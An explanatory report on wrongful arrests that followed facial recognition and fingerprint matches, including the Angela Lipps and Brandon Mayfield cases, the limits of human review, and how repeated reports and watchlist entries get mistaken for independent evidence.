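Kimberlee Williams spent six months in jail after police received incomplete descriptions of how she had been identified, according to Yu and Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). Someone had impersonated bank customers in Maryland and withdrawn thousands of dollars. The bank's investigator sent a security camera picture of the suspect to Crimedex, a mailing list for police and private investigators. Somebody on the list ran the picture through face recognition software and sent back the name and photograph of Williams, who lived in Oklahoma and had never been to Maryland. The investigator told police in one county that the identification came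 from software, but not who had run the search or how. The message to police in two other counties said only that the suspect was "recognized" as Williams, which sounds as if somebody knew her.

A search may return 20 candidates, of which the analyst forwards one without its score. The wording changes from "similar features" to "identified as", perhaps because a detective wants to know who the suspect is. The recipient may then guess at missing details, for example by assuming that the analyst searched with the best picture available.

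These omissions change how much further evidence seems necessary. Suppose the top candidate in searches of a certain kind is right 40% of the time, or odds of 2 to 3. To be 95% sure, or 19 to 1, a detective needs evidence that multiplies the odds by 28.5, such as a record of the person using a bank card near the crime. A detective who receives only a name might take it to be 90% certain, or 9 to 1, and think that evidence that roughly doubles the odds is enough. The detective might then accept a similar hairstyle as that evidence, though it adds very little because the software picked this person for looking like the suspect, and an innocent candidate would look like the suspect too.

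### The Angela Lipps case

In April and May 2025, a woman with fake identity cards took tens of thousands of dollars from banks around Fargo, North Dakota. Police in neighbouring West Fargo, who were investigating a similar fraud, ran the photograph from a fake ID through Clearview AI, a search service with billions of pictures collected from the internet. The search led them to Angela Lipps, who lived over 1,000 miles away in Elizabethton, Tennessee. *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman* (Sottile) reports that West Fargo police later described the result as "a potential suspect with similar features to Angela Lipps".

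That wording is cautious about the likeness, but a more serious doubt was whether the picture showed the suspect at all. MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* reports Fargo police chief Dave Zibolski's point that someone who uses a fake ID isn't necessarily the person pictured on it. A thief can put anybody's photograph on a card, so even a perfect search could have led to an innocent person. It is still unclear whose face was on this ID.

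West Fargo shared the result at Fargo's request. Zibolski said his detectives wrongly assumed that West Fargo had also submitted the surveillance photographs for a search. WDAY Radio's *Fargo Police chief announces changes to policy, procedure regarding artificial intelligence* reports that they also assumed the card was the one the thief had used on 9 May in a fraud they were investigating.

A Fargo detective then compared the bank video with Lipps's social media pictures and driver's licence photograph, according to Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma*. The detective reportedly wrote in court documents that Lipps appeared to match the suspect in facial features, body type and hairstyle. PPC Land's *AI facial recognition locked up the wrong woman for 5 months* reports that nobody from the department contacted her before the arrest. Lipps's lawyers say that her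 build, facial features and tattoos all differed from the suspect's, according to ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026).

*Woman files $10 million lawsuit against City of Fargo and Police detective* (Coen, 2026) includes a police timeline of what followed. Fargo sent its investigation to the State's Attorney, the county prosecutor, on 2 June. By 1 July Lipps faced charges, and a judge had issued a warrant and authorised her extradition. On 14 July a US Marshals task force arrested her at gunpoint while she was babysitting a neighbour's children. She spent 108 days in custody before the jail in Fargo booked her on 30 October. Alleged probation violations in an unrelated Tennessee case, rather than the match, may explain part of that delay.

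Fargo police say they did not learn that she was in custody until 5 December, 144 days after the arrest. Her lawyers say they have seen a 14 July email to several North Dakota officials about it. Her public defender produced bank records showing that she had been in Tennessee during the frauds. A detective interviewed her on 19 December, and four days later the police, prosecutor and judge agreed to dismiss the charges. She left jail on Christmas Eve after 163 days, having lost her home, car and dog.

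| Step | What officials knew | What they assumed | A check that could have stopped the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Fargo searches Clearview | The photograph on a fake ID resembled a picture of Lipps | The card showed the woman who used it | Searching with the bank video as well |
| West Fargo tells Fargo | Lipps was a possible suspect | The search had included the surveillance photographs | Asking which pictures West Fargo had used |
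| Fargo seeks charges | Lipps lived in Tennessee, and a detective thought she looked like the suspect | She had been in North Dakota | Getting her bank or phone records, or interviewing her |
| Marshals arrest her | There was a valid warrant | The warrant named the right woman | Almost none at the door, since Fargo would have confirmed the warrant |
| Two jails hold her | She was in custody on Fargo's warrant | The detective on the case knew | An automatic message to the detective on the day of arrest |

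Checking the match became harder at each step until a defence lawyer took up the case. West Fargo could have answered the question about the pictures in a minute, but the marshals had no reason to ask it.

The departments disagree about who should have tested the lead. West Fargo's chief, Pete Nielsen, said his officers had offered only a possible suspect, and the agencies receiving such a result are responsible for deciding whether to seek charges. His detectives did not have enough evidence to charge anyone in their own case. KVRR's *Fargo Police admit errors in Angela Lipps investigation, implement new AI policy* reports that only two trained officers may use the software. Zibolski replied that Fargo's senior officers had not known about West Fargo's system and would not have allowed its use. But Nielsen said Fargo had asked for help with the software within the previous week.

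Nielsen has a point, because Fargo held the evidence in its own cases and was seeking the charges. But a recipient can't judge a lead without knowing how the originator produced it. Lipps's lawsuit suggests that Fargo knew more than its chief described. *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, detective over wrongful arrest* (Carmenaty, 2026) reports her claim that the detective didn't disclose that the match came from the fake ID. She also alleges that North Dakota's state intelligence center, which runs searches for local police, had suggested her as a lead. Zibolski has said that Fargo had not sent its surveillance photographs to the center. When Fargo later did, the center returned other potential suspects.

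Zibolski at first defended Fargo's investigation by citing "checks and balances", according to Prairie Public's *Zibolski* (2026). He noted that a prosecutor had issued the charges and a judge had found probable cause. A week later he admitted mistakes and apologised for their effect on public trust, but he did not apologise to Lipps.

Review by a judge is a safeguard, but a judge usually sees only what the police submit. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) over the 2024 arrest of Robert Dillon alleges that police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, did not mention in their warrant application that the probe image was of low quality, or that a search of licence plate readers indicated that Dillon's vehicles had not been in the county around the time of the crime.

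Fargo stopped using West Fargo's results on 20 March 2026 and adopted a full policy five days later. The Fargo Police Department's *Facial Recognition Technology Use* (2026) treats every result as a lead, which can't be the sole basis for an arrest or probable cause. Officers need approval before a search and may send requests only to approved intelligence centers, not to other police forces. Before a case goes to a prosecutor, a supervisor must check that independent evidence supports the match.

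Officers should also submit every probe image from an incident, which directly addresses the mistake in Lipps's case. The paperwork rules are weaker. An officer must record who ran the search, what it returned and how many leads it produced, but the policy doesn't mention scores or which image produced each lead, so a prosecutor could still mistake a weak result from an approved center for a strong one.

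Lipps sued the city and the detective for $10 million in September 2026. Fargo has denied all her allegations and asked a federal judge to dismiss the suit with prejudice, meaning permanently, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026). The court had dismissed the charges against her without prejudice, so prosecutors could file them again. Fargo's interim chief made the same point in a statement to A&E Crime + Investigation's *AI Sent an Innocent Grandma to Jail for 5 Months* (2026), but accepted that the initial investigation "could have been more complete".

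### Mobile Fortify

Several people handled the Lipps result over several weeks, but US immigration agents can use a phone app called Mobile Fortify to get a name from a person's face on the street.

The app sends an agent's photograph to the Traveler Verification Service, run by Customs and Border Protection (CBP). If the service finds no match, the agent can photograph the person's fingertips, and the app searches for the prints in IDENT. A privacy document summarised by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project says that agents do not offer people a chance to refuse. The government keeps the photographs and prints for 15 years, including those that match nobody.

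The databases behind the app hold more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026). A search may cover far fewer, but if one covered them all, keeping false matches to 0.3% of searches could require a false match rate as low as 2.5 in a trillion comparisons.

404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* reports, from a CBP official's testimony, that agents scanned a detained woman twice during a 2025 immigration raid in Oregon and got two different names, both wrong. WIRED's *ICE and CBP's Face-Recognition App Can't Actually Verify Who People Are* (2026) adds that the official called the first result "a maybe" in that testimony. Agents called out the name to see whether she would react, and when she didn't, they took a second picture. The official also testified that the app did not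 show how confident the system was in a match.

If two scans of the same woman return different names, at least one name is wrong, even if nobody knows who she is. The agents had this warning only because they scanned her again. After a single scan, they would have had one name and no score that could give them reason to doubt it.

404 Media reports that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has told lawmakers that the app gives a "definitive" determination of a person's immigration status and that agents should trust it over a birth certificate. Preferring a face to a document makes some sense, because a person can carry somebody else's birth certificate. But a face comparison can at best find the right file, and that file may be as out of date as Elena's Social Security record.

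When asked about its use of face recognition in October 2025, the Department of Homeland Security said it was "not going to confirm or deny law enforcement capabilities or methods", a general reply that does not address the Oregon scans. ICE had used the app 100,000 times by February 2026, according to WIRED. The app's error rate is not public, but if one use in 1,000 returned a wrong name, that would be about 100 people.

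ICE's face-scanning app is spreading to local police. *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) reported in June that ICE plans to offer it to potentially more than 1,000 agencies. Some local police already had access by then, according to *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (Anderson, 2026). CBP has also launched a version for local officers, Mobile Identify. After a scan, it shows the officer an instruction instead of a possible match, either to contact ICE to detain the person or to let the person go. The local officer therefore has even less to question than the agent in Oregon did.

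### How well people check the software

Police forces, vendors and governments all respond to these risks by saying that a person reviews the result. Yu and Wessler list 14 people in the United States whom police wrongly arrested after a false face match. Some of them looked clearly different from the suspect. Trevis Williams was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier, and Michael Oliver had tattoos covering both arms. In at least seven cases, a witness had picked the arrested person from a photo line-up.

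The list can't show how often review fails, because it leaves out every false candidate an officer rejected and any wrongful arrest in which the police never disclosed the search. Experiments give a better idea of the failure rate.

White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested people on candidate lists from a system that screens passport applications for fraud. Participants made errors on more than half of the lists when the target was an adult and more than 60% when the target was a child. Practice alone apparently doesn't help, since passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students. Specialist examiners did better by 20 percentage points, so training and selection can help.

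In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) tested how people compare faces when they have already been given an answer. They asked 376 volunteers to rate the similarity of pairs of faces. Some saw each pair with a label saying that a computer or another person had judged the faces to be the same or different. The labels shifted the ratings by a full step on the scale. Computer and human labels had the same effect, although the volunteers trusted human judgement less.

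The labels changed how much likeness volunteers required before calling two faces a match, but not how well they could tell faces apart. Suppose a reviewer working alone accepts 84% of true matches and 16% of false ones. In the standard statistical model of such decisions, how alike two faces look to the reviewer follows one bell curve for true matches and another, overlapping curve for false ones. If a "same" label lowers the reviewer's requirement by half a standard deviation, the reviewer accepts 93% of true matches and 31% of false ones. The label usually helps because most labels are right, but when the software wrongly labels two faces "same", the reviewer is about twice as likely to accept the match as when working alone.

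Suggestions from good software improve human performance overall. *Simulated automated facial recognition systems as decision-aids in forensic face matching tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2023) reports five experiments in which people saw the decisions of simulated software that was more than 90% accurate. Their accuracy rose by 0.73 to 1.46 standard deviations, a large gain. But they still did worse than the software would have done alone, because they overruled many of its correct decisions and accepted many of its errors. They often failed to correct it even when it made errors only on pairs that people normally find easy.

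A police search without a threshold needs a human reviewer, because somebody has to be able to reject every candidate. Agencies could reasonably drop the reviewer for one-to-one checks with good photographs. Where reviewers remain, it would be better for them to record their own judgement before they see the software's. An agency could also mix in pairs of photographs known to show different people, to measure how often reviewers accept a false match.

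Neither measure would necessarily have helped Lipps. A reviewer with excellent eyesight and no bias could have compared the photograph on the card with her social media picture and correctly found them similar, but the comparison could not have shown who carried the card into the bank.

### The EU's two-person rule

Under Article 14 of the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, at least two people must separately verify and confirm an identification from a remote biometric system, such as a camera that searches for faces in a crowd, before anyone may act on it. Both must have the necessary competence, training and authority. The rule doesn't cover one-to-one verification, such as comparing a traveller with a passport.

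A second reviewer helps less when both reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. In a test by Edakoth and colleagues, volunteers accepted 21% of the hardest false matches. If two such reviewers erred independently, only about 4% of those matches would get past both. But some strangers look so alike that they fool almost everyone. If one false match in five fooled 85% of reviewers and the others fooled 5%, the average would still be 21%, but about 15% would get past both reviewers. The second reviewer would then catch less than a third of the errors that the first had missed.

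The preamble to the Act lets the person operating the system be one of the two reviewers, and suggests that it could be enough for the system's logs to record both verifications automatically. "Separately" ought to mean that the second reviewer doesn't know the first one's answer, but the article doesn't state this. The experiment by Howard and colleagues suggests that a second reviewer who sees "confirmed" on the screen will be more inclined to agree.

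National or EU law can exempt police, migration, border and asylum authorities from the two-person requirement where lawmakers consider it disproportionate. An officer watching a live camera may have only seconds before a suspect disappears into a crowd, and finding a second qualified reviewer in time could be impossible. The case for an exemption is much weaker when police search stored photographs, because they often have days. But the exemption does not distinguish between the two, and it covers authorities whose mistakes can get someone jailed or deported.

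The rule was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed it to 2 December 2027, along with the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems of this kind.

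## Repeated reports mistaken for independent evidence

In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky ruled that the US Constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". Police had jailed Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud, and he accuses the detective of relying on a face match alone. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed he had not been at the bank, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). Bot Mutiny reports that British police must also look for other evidence before acting on a match, but that inspectors found some investigators don't always do enough of this.

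Corroborating evidence supports a claim without deriving from the evidence already given for it. Phone records that place a suspect near the crime scene can corroborate a face match, but an email from another agency that repeats the match can't, although it may look like a second opinion.

Mistaking a repeated report for independent evidence can greatly inflate the probability of a match. Suppose the person in a video is equally likely to be any of 1,000 people, including Maria, so the odds that it is Maria are 1 to 999. A report then names her with a likelihood ratio of 100, meaning that such a report is 100 times as likely if she is the right person as if she is not. Multiplying the odds by 100 gives 100 to 999, a probability of about 9%. A second report of the same strength, if it is independent, raises the odds to 10,000 to 999, or about 91%.

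If the second report only repeats the first, it would have arrived whether or not Maria was the right person. Its likelihood ratio is 1, so the probability that she is the right person stays at 9%. An official who mistakes the copy for independent evidence will be 91% sure of a match that is probably false, and 99.9% sure after making the same mistake with a third report.

### Reports that are partly independent

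Many pairs of reports are only partly independent. Suppose two face recognition systems each report a match for 90% of comparisons with the right person and 0.9% of comparisons with a wrong one. The value of the second system's agreement depends on how often it repeats the first one's false matches.

| Share of the first system's false matches that the second repeats | Second report multiplies the odds by | Probability that Maria is the right person |
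|---|---|---|
| 0.9% (independent) | 100 | 91% |
| 10% | 9 | 47% |
| 50% | 1.8 | 15% |
| 90% | 1 | 9% |

A modest overlap in the two systems' errors removes much of the second report's value. If the second system repeats only one in ten of the first system's false matches, Maria is slightly more likely to be the wrong person than the right one, even with both reports.

Systems from the same vendor can make the same errors. POST names three main suppliers of face recognition to British police: NEC, Cognitec and Idemia. If two forces search the Police National Database with the same picture, they use the same algorithm and the same gallery, so the second search should return the same candidates as the first. Algorithms from different companies may also confuse the same people if the companies trained them on similar collections of photographs.

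Different software does not help if the picture itself is misleading, as the fake ID was in the Lipps case.

A human reviewer who knows the software's answer is also only partly independent of it. In the earlier example of software that labels two faces "same", a reviewer's "yes" multiplied the odds of a match by about five without the label and by only three with it. A "no" became more informative when the reviewer had to contradict the label, dividing the odds by about ten instead of about five.

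### Double counting in sensor networks

Engineers have the same problem when several sensors track one object. A shared estimate can return to its source, which then counts it again. Engineers call this data incest or rumour propagation.

Suppose a coastal station estimates a ship's position with a standard error of 10 metres. It sends the estimate to a second station that cannot see the ship, and the second station sends it back. If the first station treats the returned estimate as an independent measurement and combines it with its own, the calculated variance (the square of the standard error) halves. If both stations keep exchanging and combining their estimates, the variance halves in every round. After ten rounds, the calculated standard error will be about 30 centimetres, although nobody has measured the ship's position again.

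The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends that sensors, where possible, exchange what is new in their measurements instead of their full conclusions. The new part is the difference between what the sensor observed and what the system had predicted. Police would do the equivalent by sending another force the bank record they have just found, instead of a message saying they are now surer about the suspect.

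When engineers can't tell how far two estimates depend on each other, they can use covariance intersection. *Revisiting Split Covariance Intersection* (2025) cites a 1996 paper by J. K. Uhlmann on this problem. Ordinary fusion adds the precision of the two estimates, where precision is 1 divided by the variance. Covariance intersection takes a weighted average of them instead:

1/*V* = *ω*/*V*₁ + (1 − *ω*)/*V*₂

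Here *V*₁ and *V*₂ are the variances of the two estimates, *V* is the variance of the result, and the weight *ω* is between 0 and 1. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) explains that if both estimates have a variance of 1, ordinary fusion gives 0.5, while covariance intersection gives 1, which is no improvement in precision. As long as neither estimate's stated variance is too low, the variance of the result won't be too low either, however strongly the errors of the two estimates are correlated.

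Covariance intersection can still improve accuracy when the estimates have different strengths. Suppose one sensor is accurate to 1 metre from north to south but only 3 metres from east to west, and another is the reverse. With equal weights, the method gives about 1.3 metres in both directions. If the sensors were known to be independent, ordinary fusion would give 0.95 metres, so not knowing this makes the standard error about 41% larger.

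The guarantee doesn't carry over directly to identity matches, because a match is a claim about who someone is, not a measurement of a position. But a similar rule would average the logarithms of the likelihood ratios instead of adding them. Two reports worth 100 each would then count as one report worth 100, and the probability that Maria is the right person would stay at 9%. If the reports were independent, the right figure would be 91%, and police who followed the rule might drop a good lead. Finding out where the reports came from is usually better.

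### The Brandon Mayfield case

On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found a plastic bag of detonators in a stolen van and sent images of fingerprints, including one from the bag, to the FBI through Interpol. *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), by the US Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, describes what followed.

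The FBI's databases held the prints of more than 47 million people. A search of its criminal file returned 20 candidates, and the fourth was Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. An examiner decided that the print was his. A second examiner, who had 35 years of experience and knew the first examiner's conclusion, confirmed it, and the head of their unit agreed. Two other colleagues looked at the prints informally and noticed differences, but neither completed a comparison. The laboratory's official report did not describe the features behind the identification.

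The FBI put Mayfield under 24-hour surveillance on the day it learned of the identification, and the next day he was on a State Department lookout list. On 13 April the Spanish police reported that their own comparison was negative. The FBI sent the head of the unit to Madrid to explain its reasoning, and the Spanish agreed to look again. The FBI feared that press leaks would lead Mayfield to flee, so on 6 May it arrested him as a material witness, which allowed it to hold him without charge.

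On 19 May, a court-appointed expert also concluded that the print was Mayfield's. The same day, the Spanish police told the FBI that it belonged to Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian. The judge released Mayfield to home detention the next day, and the FBI withdrew its identification on 24 May.

### Why four examiners agreed

All four examiners compared the same two prints, which were unusually alike. Ten features of the print on the bag matched both Mayfield's and Daoud's prints. Daoud's prints were not in the FBI's database, so the search could return only other people, and the database was large enough to contain a very close match. A second examiner, even working separately, cannot remove an error caused by the similarity of the prints themselves.

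The examiners also counted some evidence twice. After finding the ten features, they began to see others in blurred parts of the Spanish print because they had already seen them in Mayfield's. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General called this circular reasoning. The examiners believed they had at least 15 points of agreement, more than the 12 that some countries require, so such a minimum would not have stopped them. They also relied on tiny details such as pores, none of which corresponded to Daoud's prints. They attributed the part of the print that didn't fit Mayfield to a separate touch, possibly by somebody else, although the ridges ran consistently across the gap.

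Some members of an international panel of experts said that knowing the first examiner's answer had tainted the second examiner's review. The Inspector General's investigators found no compelling evidence of this, partly because the court's expert had made the same mistake without any pressure to support a colleague. His mistake is better evidence against the effect of pressure than against the effect of suggestion, because the court had appointed him to review the FBI's identification and he presumably knew the answer too. In the experiment by Howard and colleagues, a label shifted people's judgements even though they had no colleague to support.

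The wider investigation seemed to support the match. Agents learned that Mayfield was a Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody dispute. The examiners did not know this when they identified him, but it later contributed to their reluctance to reconsider. One examiner admitted that the laboratory might have been more sceptical if the suspect had been someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless character from washing machine advertisements. Agents had looked into Mayfield's life only because of the print. What they found would have been true of many innocent people, and none of it specifically linked him to the bombings.

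They also found no record that he had travelled abroad, which should have counted against the match. Instead, the FBI told the judge that he might have travelled under a false name. Investigators later asked what evidence of false travel documents officials had when they first drafted that claim, and witnesses could point only to the fingerprint. The FBI was therefore relying on the fingerprint match to explain away evidence against it.

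### What the Spanish objection was worth

The Spanish laboratory's answer was probably the most independent. Its own examiners compared the prints, and they did not use the tiny details the FBI relied on. They also knew that the FBI had identified Mayfield, so they had to contradict a powerful ally. If a "no" in those circumstances divides the odds of a match by ten, as in the example of the labelled reviewer, someone who was 99% sure of the match should have dropped to about 91%, and someone who was 90% sure to about 47%.

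FBI examiners, however, worked to a standard of 100% certainty. Under Bayes' rule, no evidence can change a probability of 100%, and the laboratory behaved much the same way. Two days after the Spanish report, the laboratory was "absolutely confident" in its answer, although it had not yet asked the Spanish for their reasons. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General concluded that the laboratory should have learned those reasons first and given the prints to a new examiner who had not committed to an answer.

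Some of the confusion was over the word "negative". The FBI distinguishes excluding a person from being unable to decide, while Spanish police used "negative" for any comparison that did not produce an identification. An FBI official in Madrid first heard that the result was inconclusive. The head of the Spanish laboratory then explained that his technicians had reached a preliminary conclusion that the prints did not match. So the FBI had some reason to ask what "negative" meant, but it had an answer by 17 April, almost three weeks before the arrest.

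The judge who approved the arrest received a much weaker version of the objection. An early draft of the FBI's sworn statement said that the Spanish comparison was negative. The FBI's representative in Madrid asked colleagues not to describe the report in detail, because Spanish sources had provided it in confidence. The final statement said that the two laboratories' findings had not been consistent, but that the Spanish were believed to have "felt satisfied" with the identification after the meeting in Madrid. Spanish officials later denied that anyone at the meeting had expressed agreement. Diplomatic concerns can keep an ally's doubts out of a file that would have included its agreement.

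After the case, the Inspector General recommended that examiners record what they see in a crime scene print before they look at a suspect's, and that the FBI adopt blind verification, in which the second examiner does not know the first one's conclusion.

### Records left by earlier mistakes

Mayfield was in the criminal file because police had arrested him as a teenager for car burglary, a charge that was later dismissed. The Army had also taken his fingerprints, but the FBI had not added those to its searchable files, so the search could not have returned him without the old arrest.

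A false match can add people to a gallery in the same way. If police arrest the wrong person and store a new photograph of them, later searches can return that photograph, and nothing in it shows that it came from a mistake.

Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, now has two such photographs. Police arrested him on 8 January 2026 over a burglary 100 miles away, according to Doughty Street Chambers' *Automated facial recognition software*. Wilding and Booth's *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* reports that Thames Valley Police had run a facial recognition search on footage of a suspect in Milton Keynes, a city Choudhury had never visited. The search matched a custody photograph from 2021, when police had wrongly arrested him after somebody attacked him on a night out. They had released him without further action but kept the picture.

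The 2021 arrest did not come from a face match, so only the second photograph resulted from one match and could lead to another. Nobody has reported a later search that returned it, but Choudhury fears that one will. He sometimes has to disclose his arrests when he needs security clearance for work, and someone reading his record could take two arrests as a pattern, even though the second happened only because of a photograph from the first.

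Thames Valley Police denied that the arrest was unlawful and said it followed the officers' own visual assessment. That assessment was not independent of the search, because the software had chosen Choudhury for his resemblance to the suspect. His solicitor, Gould (2026), argues in *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested* that the officers noticed little more than that both men looked Asian. Choudhury had offered evidence of work meetings in Southampton on the day of the burglary, which, unlike another look at the pictures, could have tested the match independently of his appearance. He spent almost ten hours in custody before the officers who came to interview him saw that he was not the man in the footage.

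British police hold many photographs of people they never charged. A judge ruled in 2012 that keeping such pictures was unlawful, but nine years later the biometrics commissioner found that forces still kept most custody images indefinitely, according to Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing*. Estimates of the number held unlawfully range from hundreds of thousands to several million, Computer Weekly reports. *Big Brother Can't Watch What He Can't See* (Gould, 2026) points out that a 2012 law sets stricter rules for DNA and fingerprints.

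The loop may add little to the total number of wrongful arrests. If each record created by a wrongful arrest led to an average of 0.05 more wrongful arrests, 100 initial mistakes would grow to only about 105. The real figure is unknown. Even if it is small, the people affected are those the police have already wrongly arrested, and deleting their photographs would prevent the extra arrests.

### When agreement is good evidence

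Police could reasonably object that agreement between agencies is often real evidence, and that treating every second report as a repeat of the first would let guilty people go. The table of partly independent systems supports this objection. Even when the second system repeated a tenth of the first one's false matches, its agreement raised the probability from 9% to 47%, which is enough to justify checking Maria's whereabouts but not arresting her.

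Agreement between agencies is most convincing when they start from different samples. Daoud matched two fingerprints on the bag, the one that the FBI had attributed to Mayfield and another that the FBI had already established was not Mayfield's. A chance resemblance between one pair of prints could not explain both matches.

If the agencies have only one sample, they should use methods that tend to fail on different people, and each should record its answer before learning the others'. They can still make the same mistake when the sample closely resembles the wrong person's, as the Spanish print did.

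Agencies must also report when they find no match. Suppose investigators ask 20 agencies whether a video shows Maria, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly saying yes. If the video shows somebody else, on average one agency will still say yes. If the other 19 say no, their answers together are strong evidence that she is the wrong person. But if they don't reply, the investigators will see only the match.

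Before counting a second report as independent evidence, an official can ask whether it would have been different if the first one had been wrong. Choudhury's work meetings meet this test, because a guilty man would have had trouble proving that he was in Southampton. When an email only passes on another agency's match, the sender would have written the same words even if the match was wrong.

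## How a watchlist entry reaches other agencies and allied states

A watchlist names people whom officials should stop, question or report when a screening system finds them. An airline, a visa officer and a foreign government can all act on the same entry without seeing the evidence behind it. The main US terrorist watchlist listed about 1.1 million people in August 2024, fewer than 6,000 of them US citizens or permanent residents. These figures come from a January 2025 report by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal body that oversees counterterrorism programmes. Just Security's *Oversight Board's Watchlist Report Underscores Need for Major Overhaul* discusses the report.

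### From nomination to export

An entry begins when an FBI agent or another official nominates somebody. Analysts at the FBI or the National Counterterrorism Center vet the nomination, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorist Watchlist*. The FBI's Threat Screening Center, formerly the Terrorist Screening Center, then checks that the nomination includes enough identifying details and grounds for suspicion. If it does, the center adds the person to its central database and exports the entry to other agencies.

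The grounds for a watchlist entry must amount to reasonable suspicion, a standard that the executive branch wrote for itself. An official needs specific facts that, with sensible inferences, justify deciding that someone is "known or suspected" to be involved in terrorism. This standard requires far less than proof of a crime. Its wording also seems to let an official count another agency's suspicion as one of the facts. Between 2004 and 2007, each agency used its own standard.

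The central database is unclassified. The National Counterterrorism Center keeps the secret evidence in a separate database, which covered about 2.5 million people in 2020, according to Statewatch. Separating the two lets the government send names to airlines and local police without exposing its informants, but it also leaves most recipients unable to tell a strong case from a weak one.

Judge William Alsup described the main exports of watchlist entries in his 2014 *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Order for Relief* for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

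| List | Who runs it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| No Fly List | Transportation Security Administration (TSA) | Obliges airlines to refuse boarding |
| Selectee List | TSA | Sends passengers to extra screening |
| Known and Suspected Terrorist File | FBI | Alerts police who search for a name |
| CLASS | State Department | Warns officers who decide on visas and passports |
| TECS and IBIS | Department of Homeland Security | Warn border inspectors |
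| TUSCAN | United States, for Canada | Sends names to Canada |
| TACTICS | United States, for Australia | Sends names to Australia |

TECS can also pass entries to CLASS, so the same nomination may reach visa officers by two routes. If someone deleted it from the central database and CLASS but not from TECS, TECS could pass it to CLASS again.

An official who finds a possible name match is supposed to refer it to the center, which decides whether the traveller is the person on the list. Government auditors at GAO found that about half of the tens of thousands of possible matches referred between December 2003 and January 2006 were misidentifications. The center can catch these errors only if officials refer the matches. In a newer GAO audit, reported by The Washington Times (2026) in January, 12 of 21 state, local and tribal police officials said their officers did not consistently call the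 center when they should. Some officers may not have noticed the automated message's instruction to call. GAO worried mainly that the center would lose information about real suspects, but an officer who doesn't call may also mistake a namesake for a suspect.

### Why agencies share so widely

Before 2003, federal agencies kept at least a dozen separate terrorist watchlists. The 9/11 Commission's 2004 report describes the harm this could do. In January 2000 the CIA followed Khalid al-Mihdhar to a meeting of suspected terrorists in Malaysia and learned that he had a US visa. It later learned that another man from the meeting, Nawaf al-Hazmi, had flown to Los Angeles. Nobody put the two men on the State Department's watchlist until late August 2001, and on 11 September they helped hijack the plane that hit the Pentagon. At the time, the State Department's list had about 60,000 names, while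 the Federal Aviation Administration's no-fly list had 12.

President Bush ordered agencies to combine their lists in September 2003, and the consolidated watchlist followed in March 2004. Agencies still missed connections. In 2009 Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab's father warned the US embassy in Nigeria about him, and officials entered his name in the classified database. Nobody nominated him to the central watchlist, so he could board a flight to Detroit with a bomb in his underwear. The bomb failed to explode properly. Officials had also misspelt his name when they checked whether he had a visa, and at first concluded that he didn't.

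These cases are a strong reason for agencies to export names quickly and widely, but they don't justify doing so without a reliable way to withdraw them.

### The Ibrahim case

Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian architect, was a doctoral student at Stanford University when FBI agent Kevin Kelley nominated her for watchlisting in November 2004. In *Rahinah Ibrahim v. US Dept. of Homeland Security* (2019), judges of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit wrote that they still did not know why she had come to the FBI's attention.

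The nomination form told agents to tick the lists a person should *not* be on. Kelley instead ticked the four lists he wanted her on (CLASS, the Selectee List, and the exports to Canada and Australia) and left the No Fly List and IBIS blank. He therefore nominated her to the No Fly List and IBIS, and not to the four lists he intended.

A reviewer could not have found the mistake by comparing the form with the database, because the two matched. To find it, someone would have had to ask what threat she posed to aircraft.

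Kelley interviewed Ibrahim that December and asked about her research, her husband and Jemaah Islamiyah, a terrorist organisation she knew only from the news. She belonged to Jemaah Islah Malaysia, a professional association. Alsup did not find that Kelley had confused the two groups, although their similar names would be an obvious explanation for the FBI's interest.

On 2 January 2005 Ibrahim went to San Francisco airport with her 14-year-old daughter to fly to a conference in Hawaii. She needed a wheelchair because she was recovering from surgery. Airline staff found her on the No Fly List and called the police, who handcuffed her and held her for about two hours. Paramedics came to give her medication. A Homeland Security inspector then told her that her name was off the list. When she returned the next day, somebody told her that she was either back on the list or still on it. She could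 fly, but with a red boarding pass that marked her for extra screening.

She went on to Malaysia after the conference. In March she tried to return to Stanford, partly to see a thesis adviser who was very ill, but the airline refused to let her board. One ticket agent said there was a note by her name to call the police. She learned that the State Department had revoked her student visa on 31 January, less than a month after her removal from the No Fly List.

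### The visa office's shortcut

Emails that came out in the lawsuit show how the visa office made such decisions. On 3 January 2005, the day after the arrest, an official there had a stack of proposed revocations, including Ibrahim's, based on entries in an FBI file of suspected gang members and terrorists. The official wrote that the revocations contained "virtually no derogatory information". To find out why the FBI was investigating each person, the office would have had to contact every case agent separately. It didn't have time, and agents were slow to call back, if they did at all. So the office decided to accept "the opening of an investigation itself" as an initial sign that a person might be ineligible on terrorism grounds.

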